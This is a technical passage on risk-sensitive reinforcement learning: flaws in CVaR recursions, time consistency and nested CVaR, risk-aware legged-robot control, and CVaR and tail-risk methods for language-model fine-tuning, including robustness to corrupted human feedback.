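If the agent plans to take a1, its return is −50 with probability 0.2, 10 with probability 0.5 and 100 with probability 0.3. The worst half of the runs contains all of the −50s and some of the 10s, so the CVaR is (0.2 × −50 + 0.3 × 10) / 0.5 = −14. If it plans to take a2, the worst half is all zeros, so the CVaR is 0. Randomizing does not help (an even mix of the two actions gives −7), so the best policy is to take a2.

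The recursion returns 4. At the start, the adversary chooses the distorted probabilities, w for s1 and 1 − w for s2. The budget of 1/α = 2 allows any w from 0 to 1. The risk level in s1 is the starting level times the distortion, 0.5 × (w / 0.5) = w. For each w, the table shows the weighted average of the two states' values.

| Weight w on s1 | With a1 | With a2 | Better action |
|---|---|---|---|
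| 0 | 10 | 10 | tie |
| 0.4 | −14 | 6 | a2 |
| 0.6 | 4 | 4 | tie |
| 0.8 | 22 | 2 | a1 |
| 1 | 40 | 0 | a1 |

If the agent commits to a1, the adversary chooses w = 0.4 and the agent gets −14; if it commits to a2, the adversary chooses w = 1 and the agent gets 0. Those are the correct CVaRs. In the recursion, however, the agent picks its action in s1 after the adversary sets the risk level there. It can respond to a low w with a2 and a high w with a1, so the adversary's best choice is w = 0.6, which still gives the agent 4.

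At that point both actions are worth exactly 0 in s1. The CVaR of a1 at level 0.6 is (0.4 × −50 + 0.2 × 100) / 0.6 = 0, and a2 always yields 0. If the program happens to break the tie in favor of a1, it returns a policy with a CVaR of −14 but reports a value of 4.

In general, an agent that moves second does at least as well as one that moves first:

max over policies of min over w ≤ min over w of max over policies.

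Chow and colleagues treated the two sides as equal in one line of an induction. This swap is valid in many games because the first player can hedge by randomizing. Under CVaR, a mixture of policies is never better than the best policy in the mixture, so the usual argument fails. A finer grid removes the interpolation error but does not correct the 4, which comes from the exact recursion.

The mistake had spread to a faster version of the algorithm, a method for analyzing the safety of control systems, an extension to agents that are unsure of their model, and a motion planner for automated vehicles. Margaret Chapman and her colleagues had hinted at the problem in 2019 and 2022. Chow himself helped bring it to light through comments that Hau and colleagues credit with inspiring their article.

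### Which recursions remain correct

The equivalence between CVaR and the adversary with a limited budget still holds, because it concerns one policy at a time. For the same reason, the recursion still correctly computes the CVaR of a fixed policy if the policy's actions do not depend on the risk level. The failure counts from the grid world also remain valid, because they came from simulated runs rather than the recursion.

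Planning with the running total, as in Bäuerle and Ott's work, is also unaffected, because it uses the formula that expresses CVaR as a maximum over thresholds. The agent also maximizes over policies, and the order of the two maximizations doesn't matter. In the counterexample, a threshold of 10 gives −14 for a1 and 0 for a2, and no other threshold gives a higher value for either action.

VaR also has a correct recursion over risk levels, for a similar reason. Hau and colleagues wrote the VaR of the whole run as a maximum over the ways to divide the risk level among the next states, so again there is no need to swap a minimum with a maximum. They corrected some details of an earlier version, which mixed up the lower and upper quantiles when a range of values qualifies as the quantile.

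The problem is worse for entropic value-at-risk than for CVaR. Entropic value-at-risk adds (ln α)/β to the certainty equivalent of exponential utility and takes the highest result over all β > 0. A recursion published in 2022 overestimates it even for a fixed policy. Hau and colleagues found a formula that evaluates a fixed policy correctly, but using it to optimize the policy fails because of the same swap.

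### No single policy for every α

Chow and colleagues claimed that a single policy, defined on states and risk levels, would be optimal for every starting α. Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, proved that such a policy need not exist, so no algorithm can be guaranteed to find one.

The conflict already appears in Hau and colleagues' example. At α = 0.3, a2 is the better plan, with a CVaR of 0 against −30. All of the worst runs then pass through s1 and make up 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6 of the runs there, so the agent reaches s1 with a risk level of 0.6. At α = 0.8, a1 is the better plan, with a CVaR of 6.25 against 3.75. The runs through s1 that fall in the worst 80% make up 30% of all runs, so the level in s1 is again 0.6. At that level, the policy would have to choose a2 for a user who started at α = 0.3 and a1 for one who started at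 α = 0.8. Godbout and Durand used a version with a third action, in which starting levels of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 all lead to level 0.5 in s1 but require three different actions there.

They also explained why the recursion overestimates. The risk level both records how the adversary has spent its budget and determines the agent's action. Take a policy that chooses a2 in s1 up to level 0.6 and a1 above it. Starting from α = 0.5, the agent takes a2, and all of its worst runs pass through s1. To give those runs their full weight, the adversary would have to raise the level in s1 to 1, but at that level the policy switches to a1, which has a mean of 40. The adversary therefore stops at 0.6, and the recursion gives 4 where the true CVaR is 0. Godbout and Durand proved that the recursion never underestimates a policy's CVaR, and that it is exact only if some assignment of levels fits both the worst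 runs and the policy's actions.

They recommend computing a policy for one chosen α, as running-total methods do. They still see a practical advantage in using risk levels. Unlike a running total, a risk level always lies between 0 and 1, so the same grid suits any problem. Nobody yet knows how often the overestimate occurs in realistic problems, and so far the only way to detect it is to evaluate the policy separately.

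### When the agent changes its mind

Even when a policy is correctly computed for static CVaR, the CVaR of the whole run's return, the agent can end up overturning its original plan if it applies the same α again later. Many planners dislike this property. Shapiro and Pichler (2016), in *Time and Dynamic Consistency of Risk Averse Stochastic Programs*, trace the principle that later stages should not overturn a plan made at the first to Richard Bellman, the founder of dynamic programming.

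Suppose that s2 pays −100 instead of 10 and that α is 0.7. At the start, the worst 70% of runs consist of the 50% that go through s2 and another 20% that go through s1. The CVaR is (0.5 × −100 + 0.2 × −50) / 0.7 = −85.7 with a1 and −71.4 with a2, so the agent plans to take a2. If it reaches s1 and then computes the CVaR of its future return at α = 0.7, it gets (0.4 × −50 + 0.3 × 100) / 0.7 = 14.3 for a1 and 0 for a2. The agent switches to a1, even though its plan already accounted for the possibility of reaching s1.

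The original plan used a stricter risk level in s1. Only 20 of the 50 percentage points of runs through s1 were among the worst, so the risk level in s1 was 0.4, at which a1 is worth −50. This risk level depends on what happens in s2. If the reward in s2 were 200, a1 would be the better plan from the start, with a CVaR of 85.7 against 57.1. Shapiro (2008), in *On a time consistency concept in risk averse multi-stage stochastic programming*, proposed calling a method consistent only if optimality in each state does not depend on states that can no longer occur. Static CVaR does not meet this condition, because the best action in s1 depends on s2, which an agent in s1 can no longer reach. Exponential utility without discounting is consistent in this sense.

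This matters most for systems that replan. A robot that recomputes its plan at every step with α = 0.7 would plan to take a2 but then take a1 instead, giving its runs the worse CVaR of −85.7. A system that computes its policy once and follows it avoids this problem. So does an agent that fixes its threshold at the start and tracks the running total, because minimizing the expected shortfall below a fixed threshold is an ordinary MDP objective.

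### Applying CVaR at every step

Another response is to change the objective. Nested CVaR applies CVaR afresh at each step to the value of what follows:

V(s) = max over a of { r(s, a) + γ · CVaR_α[V(s′)] }.

Ruszczyński (2010), in *Risk-Averse Dynamic Programming for Markov Decision Processes*, derived equations of this type for a broad class of risk measures, along with value iteration and a policy iteration method that he proved to converge. The state needs no extra component. The plan never changes, because the agent in s1 applies the rule the planner assumed it would. Osogami (2012), in *Iterated risk measures for risk-sensitive Markov decision processes with discounted cost*, added that nested measures can represent some reasonable-looking preferences that no discounted expected utility can.

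The drawback is that nested CVaR is a different objective from static CVaR. In the example with −100 in s2, optimizing nested CVaR selects a1 and gives it a value of −67.3, whereas the static CVaR of a1 is −85.7. This result doesn't show that a1 is the better choice for someone who cares about the worst 70% of whole runs.

Over many steps, nested CVaR usually becomes very cautious. In *Robustness and risk-sensitivity in Markov decision processes*, Osogami (2012) proved that it is equivalent to planning against an adversary who may multiply probabilities by up to 1/α at every step, with a new budget each time. In *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Rigter (2022) gives an example with two random steps and four equally likely results, the two worst of which cost 4 and 2. At α = 0.5, the static CVaR of the cost is their average, 3. The nested CVaR is 4,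 because it assumes the worse half of the outcomes at each step.

The gap grows with the length of the run. Suppose an agent loses 1 with probability 0.5 at each of ten steps. At α = 0.5, its static CVaR is −6.2, while its nested CVaR is −10, the return from losing at every step, which happens in one run out of 1,024. But nested CVaR is not always more cautious. In the example with −100 in s2, its value for a1 was higher than the static one. The static adversary made s1 less likely, which allowed it to raise the probability of the −50 there by a larger factor. The nested adversary can't do this because its limit at each step doesn't depend on what it did earlier.

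A designer can soften nested CVaR by choosing a milder α for each step, but no general rule gives the right one. Splitting the static budget evenly over the ten steps gives an α of 0.93 per step, which yields −5.4 and is not cautious enough. Matching the static value of −6.2 requires an α of about 0.80, and with 100 such steps the required α would be about 0.93. Osogami suggested averaging CVaRs at several levels within each step, so that the agent gives extra weight to bad outcomes without ignoring good ones. This is also equivalent to planning against an adversary, and dynamic programming still solves it.

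## Uses in robots and in language-model training

Legged robots and language models have too many states for exact planning, so engineers add risk sensitivity to the learning algorithms they already use. For legged robots, that algorithm is usually proximal policy optimization (PPO), a policy gradient method that limits how much each update can change the policy. PPO uses a critic, which normally predicts the mean return from each state.

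### A critic that predicts the whole distribution

Schneider, Frey and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Risk-Aware Quadrupedal Locomotion using Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, added a distributional critic to PPO. The critic is a neural network that predicts a set of equally likely returns for each state instead of a single mean. The state's value V(s) is a weighted average of these returns. Weighting them all equally gives the mean, and averaging only the lowest fraction α gives CVaR.

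Schneider and colleagues mainly used a smoother weighting, the Wang measure. It gives the worst fraction τ of returns a total weight of Φ(Φ⁻¹(τ) + b), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and b sets the aversion to risk. At b = 1.5, the worst tenth of returns gets 59% of the weight and the best half gets 7%. At b = −1.5, the worst tenth gets only 0.3%, so the robot seeks risk. The policy receives b as an input and trains on random values between −1.5 and 1.5, so an operator can change the robot's caution while it walks.

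In simulation, cautious robots followed speed commands less closely and fell less often. They descended a steep staircase safely on every attempt but did not climb a 55 cm barrier. Risk-seeking robots usually got over the barrier but usually fell on the stairs. The average return generally rose with caution, perhaps because the boldest maneuvers often failed. The version with CVaR weights had a lower return than the versions with Wang weights. Schneider and colleagues suggest this may be because CVaR ignores part of the predicted distribution.

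They then commanded a real four-legged robot, ANYmal, to walk up two steps of different heights at 1.2 m/s. The published percentages imply eight tries per setting on the lower step and seven on the higher one, although the text reverses these numbers.

| Setting | 27 cm step: stopped / failed / climbed | 41 cm step: stopped / failed / climbed |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-averse | 2 / 4 / 2 | 6 / 1 / 0 |
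| Risk-neutral | 1 / 6 / 1 | 0 / 7 / 0 |
| Risk-seeking | 0 / 3 / 5 | 0 / 7 / 0 |

The robot could not climb the higher step at any risk setting, but a cautious setting avoided six of seven failed attempts. On the lower step, the least cautious setting worked best.

Lim and Malik (2022) showed in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Policies* that using a distributional critic to pick the action with the best CVaR in each state can fail to optimize either static or nested CVaR. An extension of the two-state example from the discussion of replanning shows how. With α = 0.7, the agent first chooses between a certain reward of −80 and a gamble that leads to s1 or s2 with equal probability. State s2 gives a reward of −100. In s1, action a1 gives −50 with probability 0.4 and 100 otherwise, and a2 gives 0.

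In s1 the rule selects a1, whose CVaR is 14.3. Gambling and then choosing a1 has a static CVaR of −85.7, so the agent takes the sure −80. But the sure −80 is worse than gambling by both the static and the nested standard. Gambling and then choosing a2 has a static CVaR of −71.4, and gambling and then choosing a1 has a nested CVaR of −67.3.

Schneider and colleagues' robot uses a different rule. PPO judges an action by r + γV(s′) − V(s), summed over several steps and averaged over sampled runs. It therefore treats risk within those steps neutrally and gives cautious weighting only to the risk that remains afterwards. Schneider and colleagues left for future work the question of how the choice of risk measure shapes the resulting policy.

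### Choosing the risk level on the ground

Zeng and Dixit (2025), in *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Bandit-Based Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion*, returned to the 2014 approach of maximizing mean return with a lower limit on CVaR, and combined it with PPO. They set the limit to follow a moving average of the current policy's VaR. Because CVaR is never above VaR, the policy's CVaR tends to stay slightly below the limit, so training keeps working to raise the returns of the worst runs.

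They trained a separate policy for each α on simulated flat ground, which took about 15 minutes. They then tested two of these policies and ordinary PPO on a Unitree Go2, a smaller four-legged robot, running each policy 15 times on each surface. The turf hid soft cones 11 cm high.

| Surface and measure | α = 0.05 | α = 0.25 | Ordinary PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat floor, reward per second | 1.05 | 1.31 | 1.35 |
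| Ramp, successful trials | 55% | 70% | 30% |
| Ramp, reward per second | 0.95 | 1.32 | 1.18 |
| Turf, successful trials | 85% | 60% | 55% |
| Turf, reward per second | 1.01 | 1.14 | 1.09 |

Most of these success rates are impossible with exactly 15 trials, so small differences between them mean little. The larger differences fit what Zeng and Dixit observed. With ordinary PPO, the robot moved fastest and lost its balance when a foot hit something unexpected. At α = 0.05, it took short steps and sometimes stood still on the ramp despite a command to walk forward.

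In simulation, too, the best α depended on the conditions. The policy with α = 0.05 had nearly twice the mean and CVaR of ordinary PPO when velocity readings drifted or commands reached the joints late. On a 20-degree incline, ordinary PPO was best.

Zeng and Dixit therefore let the robot choose its policy. It tries each one, then increasingly uses the policy that scores highest on average reward plus a bonus for less-tried policies. Within about two minutes, it settled on ordinary PPO on the flat floor and on α = 0.25 on the ramp. On turf, it ruled out α = 0.05 because that policy earned the least reward, even though it most often kept the robot from falling. Zeng and Dixit acknowledge this limitation of selecting by average reward, which undid the caution that training had added.

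### What counts as a run of a language model

A language model writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In reinforcement learning terms, the prompt is the initial state, each token is an action, and the run ends when the answer is complete. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a reward model trained on people's comparisons of answers then scores the answer. The return is this score minus a penalty for drifting away from the original model. No reward arrives before the end, so the agent doesn't need the running total of rewards that CVaR usually requires.

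A language model's score depends on both the prompt and the answer it samples, so CVaR can be computed over all answers together or separately for each prompt. The choice matters when harm is concentrated in a few prompts. Suppose a harmful answer scores −10, all others score 0, and 1% of all answers are harmful. If every prompt leads to harm 1% of the time, the CVaR at α = 0.05 is −2 either way. If one prompt in a hundred always leads to harm and the rest never do, the CVaR over all answers is still −2, but the per-prompt CVaRs average −0.1, which equals the mean score. A method that averages per-prompt CVaRs therefore gives no extra weight to the dangerous prompt.

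### One model for every risk level

Chaudhary and colleagues (2024) introduced CVaR to language-model fine-tuning in *Risk-Averse Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*. Their method ranks the sampled answers to each prompt by return and trains on the lowest, which form the tail. It requires a separate model for each α. In *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) kept the objective but trained a single model that takes α as an input. A small network converts α into a mixture of five sets of extra parameters, which add about 1% to the model's size. Another network predicts the CVaR threshold for each prompt and α.

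In theory, α should make no difference here if the model is perfectly trained and sufficiently flexible. The return of an answer y is r(y) − c · ln(p(y)/p₀(y)), where r is the reward model's score, c is the weight of the penalty, and p and p₀ are the probabilities of y under the new and the original model. The mean return is highest when p(y) is proportional to p₀(y) · exp(r(y)/c). Every answer then has the same return, so the CVaR equals the mean at every α. No policy has a CVaR above its mean, so this policy also has the highest possible CVaR. The choice of α matters only because real models fall short of this optimum.

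Liu and colleagues ran their main tests on Pythia-70M, a very small model, and repeated them on models with up to 8 billion parameters. They trained at α = 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 and tested at levels in between. The table shows the CVaR of the harmlessness score for the small model, with standard deviations of about 0.2 for the fine-tuned versions.

| Model | CVaR at α = 0.2 | CVaR at α = 0.8 |
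|---|---|---|
| Original model | −2.83 | −2.38 |
| Original model with α stated in the prompt | 0.98 | 1.63 |
| Chaudhary and colleagues' method, α = 0.9 | 5.57 | 8.74 |
| Chaudhary and colleagues' method, α = 0.1 | 8.48 | 9.14 |
| Chaudhary and colleagues' method, trained at the tested α | 8.58 | 9.21 |
| Single model with α as an input | 8.54 | 9.19 |

On harmlessness, the single adjustable model nearly matches models trained for each level, but so does the model trained only at α = 0.1, which even beats the one trained at α = 0.9 when both are tested at 0.8. A designer could therefore simply train for caution on this task. An adjustable α was more useful for writing positive movie reviews, where the adjustable model scored 0.90 at the 0.8 level and the model trained at α = 0.1 scored 0.79, although the results varied widely between training runs.

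These scores come from automatic scoring models, so Liu and colleagues also had another language model compare answers for harmlessness. It chose the separately trained models' answers in 53% to 56% of comparisons. How to choose α for a particular use is still an open question.

### Comparing whole distributions of harm

Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, took the tail over prompts and answers together. They built on Safe RLHF, which trains one model to score helpfulness and another to score harm, and then maximizes mean helpfulness under a limit on the mean cost, meaning the harm score. Their method, RAD, replaces this limit with a requirement based on stochastic dominance. One cost distribution is better than another in this sense if its cost is no higher at any quantile. RAD measures the improvement over the starting model as

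∫ w(q) · (Q_old(q) − Q_new(q))⁺ dq,

where Q(q) is the cost at quantile q, and requires it to reach a set minimum, 10 in the experiments. The weights w determine which costs matter. Uniform weights cover all quantiles equally, and weights on only the highest costs correspond to CVaR.

The formula leaves out quantiles where the new model has higher costs. With uniform weights, cutting the cost by 20 on the safer half of answers meets the minimum, even if the worst tenth becomes far more harmful. RAD therefore guarantees the full reduction in CVaR only if costs don't rise anywhere in the weighted tail. Chittepu and colleagues report that such increases typically fade as training converges.

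The test model was Qwen2.5-3B, which has 3 billion parameters. The harm model classified answers as safe or unsafe. GPT-4o-mini compared answers given to adversarial prompts from HarmBench, which was not used in training.

| Method | Safe answers | HarmBench: wins / ties / losses against Safe RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 55% | 11.5% / 20.4% / 68.1% |
| Safe RLHF | 93% | – |
| RAD, uniform weights | 92% | 38.0% / 22.2% / 39.8% |
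| RAD, VaR weights | 88% | 39.6% / 28.6% / 31.8% |
| RAD, CVaR weights | 97% | 28.6% / 46.5% / 24.9% |
| RAD, exponentially rising weights | 96% | 28.0% / 52.2% / 19.9% |

Comparing whole distributions with uniform weights brought no clear benefit over Safe RLHF. The gain came from emphasizing the tail. CVaR weights more than halved the share of unsafe answers, but they made the answers less helpful and raised the mean cost above that of Safe RLHF. Exponentially rising weights kept helpfulness about the same. The smaller differences on HarmBench are uncertain because each method had only three training runs.

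### Seeking risk to find new solutions

In mathematics, a rare good answer can be more useful than a reliably mediocre one, because a checker can pick it out. Researchers measure this with pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Ordinary reinforcement learning usually raises pass@1 but narrows the range of solutions the model produces, and for large k it can leave pass@k lower than before training.

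Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models*, used exponential utility with the sign of β reversed to counter this. They modified GRPO, an algorithm that samples several answers to a prompt and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. In their version, an answer with reward r gets the update weight

(1/b) · ( exp(b·r) / average of exp(b·r) − 1 ),

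where b is −β. If one answer out of 16 is correct, b = 2 gives it a weight of 2.14, against 0.94 in the ordinary algorithm. If 15 are correct, the single wrong answer gets −0.43 instead of −0.94. The model thus learns more from rare successes on hard problems and less from rare mistakes on easy ones.

This helps a model leave a mediocre solution it already favors. The ordinary update can strengthen common, fairly good answers so much that a better but rarer one becomes less likely. In a test with 100 possible actions, the policy started near an action worth 0.6, while the best was worth 1. Ordinary training got stuck at 0.6, while training with b of at least 4 reached 1. Raising b too far slows learning, and Jiang and colleagues recommend b = 2 for language models.

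The table gives average pass@1 and pass@32 over six mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | Before training | GRPO | Risk-seeking GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 6.7% / 30.5% | 21.4% / 37.5% | 21.3% / 42.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 4.9% / 28.7% | 26.6% / 45.3% | 28.6% / 48.3% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 14.8% / 38.4% | 27.7% / 48.1% | 30.3% / 53.1% |

On the 7B model, a rival method that targets pass@k directly reached 51.0% on pass@32 but only 26.2% on pass@1. The risk-seeking version was less reliable than GRPO on about 3% of the problems that GRPO always solved, but it could solve 8% of those that GRPO never solved in 1,024 attempts. For two other models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, risk-seeking training did not beat the untrained model at large k. Jiang and colleagues suspect that the best solutions were too far from anything these models already produced.

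### Harms of one in 10,000

CVaR multiplies an outcome's weight by at most 1/α, which is 20 at α = 0.05. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer, scored −10, once in 10,000 answers, and all others score 1. The harmful answers lower the mean by 0.0011 and the CVaR by 0.022, because they make up only one in 500 of the worst 5% of answers. A change that eliminated them but lowered every other score by 0.03 would reduce the CVaR, so training to maximize CVaR would discourage it.

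Exponential utility has no such ceiling. At β = 1, the harmful answer gets exp(11), or about 60,000, times the weight of an ordinary one. But under either objective, the usual training method can learn directly from the harmful answer only if it samples that answer. RAD draws two answers per prompt, so it would need an average of 5,000 passes through the prompts to sample a harmful answer to a given prompt. Lowering α to 1 in 10,000 would remove the ceiling, but training could then use only one answer in 10,000.

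In *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025), Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues trained a second model to generate bad answers. It learns to sample each answer y with probability proportional to p(y) · exp(−βr(y)), where p(y) is the main model's probability of giving that answer and r(y) is its reward. This distribution favors low-reward answers that the main model might still give, and is also the worst case in the adversarial interpretation of exponential utility. Training then makes the main model less likely to give these answers, while ordinary reinforcement learning maintains its average reward.

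In a small test with two-token answers, Zhao and colleagues could calculate the probability of an offensive answer exactly. Ordinary training reduced it quickly and then stalled, while their method kept reducing it without lowering the average score. With models of 135 million and 1 billion parameters and longer answers, their method also achieved a better trade-off between average return and the frequency of bad answers, even though it made half as many updates to the main model to offset the extra computation for the second model. It may work less well on models that are already safe, because the second model then finds few bad answers to learn from.

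A rare harm is easier to measure than to remove, and a developer can use estimates of its probability to check whether risk-averse training has reduced it. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) used importance sampling to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. Their estimates matched direct counts that required 10 to 20 times as many samples.

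### Harm that the reward model misses

The reward model's scores determine which answers belong to the tail, so CVaR training leaves out a harmful answer that gets a high score. Zhao and colleagues' second model would not target that answer either, because it searches for low scores. Angell and colleagues' estimates similarly depend on the judge that labels answers as harmful.

The opposite mistake also matters. An answer that wrongly scores low enters the tail, where it can receive up to 1/α times its normal weight. Ni and Lai (2026), in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, analyzed this for an agent that learns from comparisons, up to C of which an attacker reverses. When the agent knows the transition probabilities, its total shortfall in CVaR over K episodes is at most of the order

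(d/κ) · √(K/α) + dC/(κα),

apart from logarithmic factors and smaller terms. Here d is the number of features that determine the reward, and κ measures how strongly people's choices respond to differences in reward. Going from α = 1 to α = 0.05 multiplies the term for ordinary learning by about 4.5 and the term for false labels by 20.

The algorithm gives less weight to comparisons that involve poorly understood features, and it sets the weight before the label arrives, so a single false label cannot move the reward estimate far. Under four kinds of simulated attack, the weighted method consistently had a smaller shortfall than the same method without weights.

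The guarantee assumes that the reward is a linear function of known features and that the agent knows an upper limit on the number of false labels. It is most useful when false labels are rare. If people misjudge a fixed share of comparisons, for instance because they consistently overlook one kind of harm, the number of false labels, C, grows in proportion to the number of episodes, K. The bound on the average shortfall per episode then stops shrinking, no matter how long the agent trains.
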